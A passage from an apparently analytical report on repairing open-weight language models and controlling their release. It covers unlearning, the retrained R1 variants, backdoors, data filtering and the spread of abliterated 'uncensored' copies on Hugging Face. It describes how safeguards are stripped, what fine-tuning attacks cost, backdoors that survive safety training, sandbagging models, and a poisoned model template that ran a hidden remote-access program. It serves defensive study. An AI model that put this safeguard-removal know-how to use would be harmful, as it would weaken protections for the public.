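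- Resetting the entries for particular names in the small model's vocabulary cut recall to 6%. Copying the entries from a similar model brought it back to about 80%, although the copied entries carried some knowledge of their own. Few newer models have separate entries for whole names, so the method wouldn't transfer well.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training can't by itself justify releasing an open-weight model. Their evidence supports this for the methods and small models they tested. A larger model might store its skills more separately, or less so, and removing a skill like biological weapons design may differ from removing Perl. They also say that it isn't yet critical to remove abilities from the weights of open models. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack without human help.

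### Two retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity released R1 1776, its repaired version of R1, in mid-February 2025. To make it, the company identified about 300 topics that R1 censored, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers, and retrained the model on new answers. It did not disclose the sources of those answers. The model card, *R1 1776*, says that people and language models checked the result on more than 1,000 examples, and that scores on mathematics and reasoning stayed level with the original's.

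Outside testers soon found censored answers. In March, China Media Project tested the free version that Perplexity hosted. The model's English answers on most of the sensitive subjects were more nuanced than R1's, but its Chinese answers had barely changed and still included the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

Quantisation may explain this. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search that uses each subject a model refuses to discuss to find related ones. They ran it on a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when stored at 8 bits per weight, but none of them when stored at 16 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the 16-bit version but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. Perplexity had fixed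 the problem by 8 April. China Media Project ran its test before then, so it may have used the 8-bit version, though this can't be confirmed from either study.

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776, the retrained model, on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. It censored none of them, but its answers were not always accurate, a problem that counting refusals alone would have missed. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776's answer was more accurate than one they had managed to get from the original R1. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer as more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 did so 62.5% of the time. The standard error for 600 comparisons is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The judging models could be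 biased, and choosing one answer as more accurate doesn't show how many errors the other contains.

Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, on 17 April. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned keywords into questions, translated them, and had R1 and Microsoft's internal models draft the answers. This produced about 350,000 training examples. Microsoft added 110,000 examples about safety, because a model that learns to answer political questions might also start answering dangerous ones.

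In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. The difference is about seven prompts and could easily be due to chance. MAI-DS-R1 also gave harmful answers less than half as often as the original R1 on a set of 320 requests. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, also reports that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a mathematics test in Chinese, which conflicts with Perplexity's statement that the retraining had not affected reasoning. All these figures come from Microsoft, which was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

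The retraining also changed behaviour unrelated to Chinese politics, so a company that installs another organisation's repair also gets that organisation's other decisions. In one of Hassan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man". R1 and R1 1776 try to supply them, while MAI-DS-R1 declines because of copyright.

Neither company's published tests covered the insecure code that R1 wrote when a prompt mentioned Tibet, which CrowdStrike reported only after both repairs had come out. The retraining may have fixed that problem, left it unchanged or made it worse. Neither repair carried over to DeepSeek's next release, so anyone who wanted an uncensored R1-0528 had to start again with the new weights.

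### Why a removed behaviour can come back

Fine-tuning often hides an ability or a habit without deleting it. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 not to discuss certain events, but Naseh and colleagues still got answers from it that showed the knowledge remained. Perplexity then trained R1 to discuss those events, but storing the weights less precisely brought the refusals back, so this training hadn't deleted them either.

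The Perl results are stronger evidence. A model can't learn a programming language from eight examples, so one that writes working Perl after seeing eight must have kept most of the skill. UK AISI's tests of deliberate underperformance gave similar evidence, since training on one correct answer restored the performance of both models that had been hiding their ability.

Quick recovery is weaker evidence that a single fact was still in the model, because a model that had truly forgotten the capital of Canada could learn it again from one example. The yes-or-no test is more useful for single facts because it involves no retraining.

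Training may sometimes remove knowledge from a model. In Proud and Fram's experiments with film directors, five models had a defence meant to mislead attackers about where refusal is stored. Abliteration cut their refusal rates from at least 98.6% to 3.1% or less, but they then named the right director in only 0% to 46% of cases, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. Given four names, they still ranked the right one first at least 94% of the time. The loss may have come from the defence or from damage done by the attack. The attack also wasn't designed to recover facts, so a better one might have recovered them.

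### Removing a backdoor

A backdoor is also a learned behaviour, but whoever repairs it may not know what triggers it. If the trigger is known, the repairer can fine-tune the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. Even if this works for the exact trigger, a slightly different phrase may still set off the backdoor. Microsoft's researchers found that approximate triggers often do, so the repairer should test many variants.

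If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, further training on ordinary examples is unlikely to remove the backdoor. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study. The repairer would also have no way to tell whether the training had worked, because the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts before and after.

Going back to an older copy is safer if the user has one they can trust. If somebody added the backdoor while fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, for example, a user can discard that version, download OpenAI's weights and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. This doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor, or if poisoned text introduced it during pre-training.

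### Checking a repair

Before changing anything, the repairer should record how the original model does on every test, and set aside some test prompts that will play no part in the training. The checks can then go in this order:

1. Test the flaw again in new wordings, languages and kinds of task. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. A tester who used only summaries would have concluded that there was nothing to repair.
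2. Check that the new answers are correct, then test abilities that the repair was not supposed to affect. These should include close neighbours of whatever the repairer removed, general skills in each language used for the training, and refusals of dangerous requests, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken.
3. Repeat the tests on the files that people will actually run, including quantised versions, converted formats and copies with an adapter merged in.
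4. Retrain the repaired model briefly, and see whether the old behaviour returns. One run should use a few examples of that behaviour, to imitate someone trying to bring it back. Another should use ordinary data, to imitate a customer who adapts the model for a harmless purpose.

The third check matters because quantisation can erase a small correction. Suppose the repair moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and the compressed format can store only 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both values are then stored as 0.50. If this happens to enough of the weights that matter, the compressed model behaves like the unrepaired one. Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which 4-bit storage brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

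A behaviour can survive the loss of many small weight changes, so comparing the weights files is no substitute for running the tests. Proud and Fram took eight adapters that weakened refusals and merged them into 16-bit models. Rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of harmful requests each model answered, out of 200, changed by no more than eight.

Retraining tests need a comparison, because a model can pick up some behaviours quickly even if it never had them before. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples with 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. The retrained model censored 95.5% of the Taiwan questions, and with only ten such answers it still censored 82%. So if 30 examples make a repaired R1 censor again, this doesn't prove that the old behaviour was still there. The tester should use the same examples to train a similar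 model that never had the behaviour, and check whether the repaired model changes faster.

If retraining fails to bring the behaviour back, the test may also have just been too weak. The tester should first confirm that it can undo another repair of about the same strength. Proud and Fram found that their attacks couldn't undo such a repair for facts about film directors, so they didn't use those attacks to judge one of their more targeted edits.

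The run with ordinary data can show whether fine-tuning might undo the repair by accident. Many people train models on text written by other models, and a model trained on R1's text can pick up its political positions. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained a model on R1's output, and China Media Project found that its answers described Taiwan as an integral part of China. Someone who fine-tuned R1 1776 on answers from the original R1 could unintentionally bring the censorship back. It is harder to determine how many steps of deliberate retraining a safeguard can survive, and this matters most before release.

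### Who a repair protects

A good repair helps the people who install it. A newspaper that wants direct answers about Tiananmen can use the 16-bit version of R1 1776, provided it checks the facts, and doesn't need DeepSeek's agreement to do so. Getting people to use a repair is a separate problem. According to a January 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, no provider on OpenRouter had served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025.

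The repair has no effect on anyone who uses the original model, which matters most when the flaw is a dangerous ability. Suppose somebody invented an unlearning method that passed all of Proud and Fram's tests, and Z.ai used it to publish a version of GLM-5.3 that couldn't build cyberattacks. Attackers could keep using the version they had already downloaded, without having to retrain the new one or find a clever way to question it.

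## Acting before release, while a fix still reaches everyone

If Z.ai had removed GLM-5.3's ability to build cyberattacks before publishing the weights, attackers could not have kept an older version that still had it. Until publication, the developer decides who can run the model and can fix it for everyone, including careless users and attackers, without anyone having to install an update. The developer can also postpone or cancel the release.

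A developer can add refusal training in the last few weeks before release, but to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, it has to choose the training text before pre-training begins. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may discover a poor choice only at the end of a long training run. Few companies would pay to repeat such a run because of a late test result.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

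In a staged release, the developer gives selected testers access before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, according to a Z.ai statement on the website traeai.

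Z.ai held back only the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that customers could already use the model through a subscription or Z.ai's paid programming interface. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. A correction during those two weeks would have reached every customer at once.

The company described three kinds of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are stored in the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

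The model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not say what the partners tested in their security assessments, what they found, or what Z.ai changed as a result. Z.ai set the release date when it announced the model, and nothing in the card suggests that a partner could have postponed it. The Italian company noze, in a piece also titled *GLM-5.3*, dates publication to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule.

Outside evaluators then found weaknesses that a basic safeguard test should have caught. Fasano and colleagues usually got past the safeguards with simple techniques, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. The partners may have measured only the model's ability, or tested it behind Z.ai's filters, or reported a weakness that Z.ai didn't fix. Each would need a different fix next time, which is a good reason for developers to publish what their testers found.

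The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the model. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also offered to scan projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is very little time for volunteers to patch software, as the slow repairs under Project Glasswing showed.

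Even such a short delay is unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. Wagner's colleagues wrote a risk framework with Z.ai staff, so his view isn't fully independent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news article about Chinese developers, that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

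Z.ai kept one control after publication. According to noze, the licence requires any company with revenue above $10 billion in twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. That covers only the largest cloud companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without this clause, and by 2 September Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of it, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

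### What outside testers need

Testers need the model that people will download, without the developer's filters and in the compressed formats that most users run. They also need to be able to change it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks full-access audits and careful choice of training data as the two most important tools for managing open-weight models.

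Before releasing a model openly, a developer can let testers fine-tune it on harmful data. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service would normally try to block such data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using the same service as a step towards an open release has reason to allow the data, because the developer wants to see realistic misuse while it can still respond. The testers can work on the developer's own machines, which lowers the risk that the weights leak before the developer has decided to publish them.

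Two weeks is probably too short for all this. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out. A team that started on GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and worked at the same pace would have finished on 5 September, 11 days after noze's date for the release. CAISI also didn't fine-tune GLM-5.2, and a developer needs more time to correct a problem and have the testers check the correction. Three weeks of testing, two of repair and one of retesting would take six weeks.

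The testers' findings must also be able to change the release decision. OpenAI consulted outside reviewers about gpt-oss but made the decision itself. A developer could bind itself more tightly by setting the conditions for release before testing starts. It might promise to withhold the weights if an expert team with a stated budget can raise the model above a stated level of ability, which would be more useful than a promise about refusals alone. It might also allow the team to publish its result either way.

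Long delays also hurt defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work. Early access for vetted defenders reduces this harm, but it leaves out everyone the developer hasn't vetted.

Between private testing and releasing the weights, a developer can also let the public try a model. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, people used it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without being told whose model it was. A trial like this shows how ordinary people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it, but not what they would do with the weights.

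Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can then cut off a user at any time, but the two machines have to exchange messages for each new piece of text, which slows the model down. Researchers also have little understanding of how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than the 753 billion in GLM-5.3.

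### Leaving the knowledge out

These stages make the published weights safer only if the developer changes the model. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether such filtering makes a model harder to tamper with.

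They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion word pieces of text. One model saw unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats, using a filter with two stages:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then searched the training text for those terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed at this point.
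2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removed those above a set threshold.

Running the filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. The classifier, which does most of the filter's computing, used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

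The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that the word list catches, such as a news story that mentions pathogens twice. The researchers' strongest filter left out the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. A weaker filter used the classifier on the final text only and removed 5% of it. Both filters removed a good deal of ordinary science, though the researchers kept the total amount of training text the same for every model.

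O'Brien and colleagues tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP's harmless biology questions. A model that knows no biology can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability it gave each one.

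The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but a safeguard added after training lowered the score further. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. These standard tests could easily miss a gap in a narrow field of legitimate biology, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects the tests don't cover.

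In the main experiment, the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million word pieces. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid these later safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore much less likely to weaken its safeguards by accident.

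One attack, which altered the model's activations without changing its weights, did surprisingly well at raising multiple-choice scores but didn't raise scores on the harder version. The researchers suspect that it taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

They also had a language model rewrite the biology documents in the training text to include errors, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. Training on the altered documents had no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

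### Where filtering fails

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, each easy to answer from the paper's abstract and hard to answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker can supply missing information the same way, by pasting in a textbook chapter or connecting the model to a search engine.

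O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for the right paper could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for a single fact than for a task that requires finding and combining dozens of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be worse at such tasks than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

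Some of the models had a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which is training that scrambles a model's activations when it reads about the unwanted subject. These models resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

This weakness may help explain why a similar attempt by OpenAI was less successful. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training text for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but model cards often omit how much text the developer removed, so outsiders can't compare the two attempts properly. The larger gpt-oss model also has 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was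 trained on trillions of word pieces, so it may have pieced together more from the text that remained. OpenAI's simulated attackers also gave it a web browser, which supplies missing information much as the abstracts did.

Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. If they are right, a developer can't replace refusal training with a filter.

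Hacking skill is even harder to filter out, because the text that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to write and defend software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. All of GLM-5.3's extra skill came from post-training, so filtering the pre-training text would not have prevented the increase. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew further than the company had intended. To prevent this, Z.ai would have had to test for exploit-building during post-training and change the rewards when the scores began to rise.

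*Deep Ignorance* covers one subject and one size of model, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original biology test. The models weren't trained to hold a conversation or use tools. The UK AI Security Institute mentions a similar result from Anthropic, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one team's work. It is much less certain that the finding holds for a model as large as GLM-5.3, since a larger model may learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses.

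### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that already has a trained model can still try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Circuit breaking is one method. Another is to simulate attacks during training. In simplified form, the formula is the one for unlearning with a single change:

L(θ) = λ × E_retain(θ) − E_forget(A(θ))

The change is A(θ), the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. Training is therefore meant to keep the error on the unwanted material high even after an attack.

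Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of a dangerous answer to 0.01, but 100 steps of fine-tuning would bring it back to 0.90. Ordinary unlearning calculates the error from the probability before fine-tuning, as −ln 0.01, or 4.6, which is high enough that training is nearly finished. The new formula uses the probability after fine-tuning, which gives −ln 0.90, or 0.1, so training continues to adjust the weights to make the fine-tuning attack less effective.

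The method takes a lot of computation because each round of training includes a whole simulated attack. It also prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones, and a real attacker can choose different data, a different training speed or more steps. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a well-known method of this type, because it is computationally demanding and delicate. In earlier tests, it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models noticeably less fluent.

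Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues found that in other researchers' tests, the best defence lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. Part of this gap arises because the developers count examples rather than steps. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples is only 625 steps. That doesn't explain the defences that failed within dozens of steps, but a team testing its own defence also has less reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* is also self-reported, though the researchers have published the models so others can check it.

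In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, and lists reliable unlearning among the methods that researchers still need to develop. In November, Proud and Fram found that a little retraining undid much of the unlearning they had done.

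### What tampering costs an attacker

The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly six seconds a step. The table converts steps into time and money for a model of that size, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour.

| Fine-tuning steps | Time on two chips | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 minutes | $0.50 |
| 300 | 31 minutes | $3 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $100 |

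On a model with 70 billion weights, 10,000 steps would cost about $1,000. The attacker may need several attempts to find settings that work, but ten failed attempts on the smaller model would cost only about $1,000 in total.

These sums would deter very few people who know how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. The well-funded group in OpenAI's study, with at least $1 million for computing, could pay for the $100 attack 10,000 times. A person who has never trained a model gives up before the first step, so a safeguard that lasts 50 steps works as well against them as one that lasts 10,000.

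Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous data might be harder to assemble than these harmless stand-ins. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and an attacker who can get by with published papers would pay far less.

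Only one group has to pay to modify the model, because others can then download the modified version. High costs therefore offer the most protection when the few people who can afford them don't want to share that version, or when hosts quickly remove it.

Attackers can also ignore a resistant model if an equally capable one without a filter is already public. A filter is therefore most valuable in the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability, and it stays that valuable only as long as other developers filter their models too.

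## Reaching the copies already in circulation

If Z.ai found a serious flaw in GLM-5.3, it could replace the weights on its own Hugging Face page within minutes, or take the page down. Replacing or removing the other copies would depend on the host, the hobbyists who compress and modify models, the inference providers, and everyone with a copy on a private machine.

### From the developer's page to private machines

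The table shows how a repair or a withdrawal spreads to copies already in circulation. The speeds are rough estimates for someone who has heard about the problem and wants to act. Many people won't hear about it or won't want to act.

| Where the copies are | Who can act | How fast | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's page | The developer | Minutes | Every copy made earlier |
| Hugging Face or another host | The host's staff | Minutes to delete a file, perhaps weeks to find it and decide | Copies on other hosts, and new uploads under other names |
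| Quantised copies | Whoever converted them | Hours | Conversions whose makers have lost interest |
| Fine-tuned models and merges | Whoever made them | Days, because they have to train or merge again | Models that don't name their parent |
| Inference providers | Each company | Hours | Companies that prefer the old version |
| Private machines | The owner | Whenever the owner likes | Anyone who hasn't heard or doesn't want the change |

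Microsoft took down the official pages for Mage-Flow, a small image model, but other people's converted versions stayed up, according to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which allows this kind of copying.

Some people keep copies of a model without meaning to. When several of Meta's language models temporarily disappeared from Hugging Face, one user's old code could no longer find them online but still worked offline, apparently because the software had saved the files earlier. The user asked in a forum thread, *Page 404 for huggingface.co/facebook/bart-large-mnli*, whether Meta had given any warning.

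A changed file reaches only the people who download it afterwards, as an attack in November 2026 showed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five "uncensored" models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, that an outside scan of the host found to be malicious. In two of them the uploader had hidden a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer. On 26 November the uploader changed the template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt, so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the program. Anyone who had downloaded the models earlier had the hidden program but was protected because they didn't have the command. A repair published in the same way would not have reached them either.

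### The people who make the copies

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been removed, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per model.

Removing safeguards and repackaging models are usually the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards, and only 24% of them also made compressed copies. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, mostly other people's, into formats that run on home computers. The largest of these accounts, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussions on its request page.

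The average number of copies per model varies widely by producer. One producer, huihui-ai, uploaded 192 modified models, and others made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of them, or more than nine per model. Other producers' models average about two. Deleting an original therefore helps least when the model is popular.

10a Labs considers the repackagers a better target because three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. But converting a model takes few resources and is mostly automatic, so others could take over the work. Banning whole accounts would also remove a lot of harmless material. One of the three, RichardErkhov, has more than 26,000 models, of which the researchers counted 364 as uncensored.

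Triangle104, another of the three, had published 936 of the copies, but its profile and models are no longer on Hugging Face. Their disappearance could have been a good test of the idea, but 10a Labs doesn't report whether downloads fell. It writes that downstream copies persist, without saying how many.

New modified models are also appearing faster. Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internals. Then a free tool called Heretic automated the work, and the number of new original modifications rose from about 89 a month to about 338. As long as the developer's own weights are online, someone can remake a deleted version from them.

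### Inference providers as a point of control

Very large models are harder to spread this way because few people can run them. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so it needs about 377 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, while a good gaming computer's graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Most people who want to use the model have to go through a company, which can replace the weights, add a filter or close an account. These companies are the best channel available for a repair because persuading them is much easier than finding everyone who downloaded the file. OpenRouter, for example, listed 19 providers of gpt-oss-120b.

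The usage figures for small models suggest the opposite. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories it identified were for models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the largest of these needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program and model library for running models on one's own machine. Only 77, about 5%, used the paid service or custom model of Venice.ai, the most commercially developed seller in the study.

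Medium-sized models also spread easily. Hugging Face lists 2.77 million downloads for one uncensored version of Alibaba's 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The site's public counts cover only the past 30 days, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains, and they are a poor guide to the number of users. None of these figures shows how people use a model as large as GLM-5.3.

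Even for the largest models, control through providers works only if the providers want to exercise it. On 31 August 2026, six days after the date noze gives for the release of GLM-5.3's weights, a startup called Abliteration began selling access to a version with the refusals removed. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the company offers it for offensive hacking work and for testing other AI systems. The service still won't write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so a provider can keep some limits while dropping others. But the company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises that the service retains nothing by default, which would leave investigators with less evidence after an attack.

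Other companies sell similar access. Featherless' *Best Uncensored AI Models 2026* (2026) offers a range of such models at a flat rate with "nothing to download". Venice.ai paid the maker of a popular uncensored series for a custom version, and other people then put 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. 商傳媒 reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to American companies selling dangerous abilities without any oversight.

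An attacker can also rent the hardware and run the original weights. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes each can hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour costs $24 an hour, which would deter casual users more than organised criminals.

### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face can delete a model from the site where most people look for it. Its content policy, as captured in August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lets the company remove content or suspend accounts. The policy requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their models will produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

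A model with its refusals removed will write malicious code if someone asks for it, but it will also answer medical questions and write violent fiction. Whether the policy covers such a model depends on what "designed" means.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of its public models. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

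Researchers who didn't rely on tags found more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models. Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of them (16.5%) as unsuitable for some audiences, a label that doesn't remove the model. 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories by March 2026, including merges and a few datasets.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as abliterated for offensive cyber. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same user, Audnai, still online. Its title was nearly the same but left out the words about hacking. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

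So Hugging Face seems to have objected to the advertising more than to what the model could do, although the two files may have differed. But a GLM-5.3 derivative from another user, dealignai, was still available even though its description called it "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have used it to produce working ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

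The number of uploads explains part of the inconsistency. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, and the malware scan in late November covered 3.27 million, an increase of about 2,200 a day even after deletions. Nobody can test that many models by hand, so the company relies partly on user reports. But according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion. That is suitable for reporting a backdoor, but a tester who finds a dangerous ability should report it privately.

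### The arguments over removal

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that doing this is still different from finding a finished model on a popular website. This is the better argument for removal, because it holds even if only some would-be attackers are unskilled or lazy. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the benefits of such models don't outweigh the risks.

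Some users appear to intend harm. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could have served good or bad ends. A language model sorted the applications and no person checked its accuracy, so the percentages are approximate.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, describes safety training as censorship and says that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". 何 reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an obvious interest in believing this, and the GitHub figures neither confirm nor refute it. But Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws.

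Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in to the company's systems. After that experience, Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, advised other companies to have an open model ready before they need one. But Z.ai's ordinary release of GLM-5.2 may have been enough for the investigation, so the episode is a good argument for keeping open models available, and a weaker one for hosting versions advertised as attack tools.

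Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no limits. He suggests research into letting users customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

The benefit of removing a copy also depends on the original model. Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards without modifying it, so a would-be hacker who can't find an abliterated copy can do nearly as well with Z.ai's own version. Removal would make more difference for a model whose safeguards usually hold, or for one trained to be better at attacks. Hugging Face would do best to concentrate on models with added harmful skills and those sold for crime, and to publish its reasons when it removes one.

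### Image models that moved from Civitai

People have used modified open image models to make fake nudes of real people and sexual abuse images of children, and there has been a takedown on one site.

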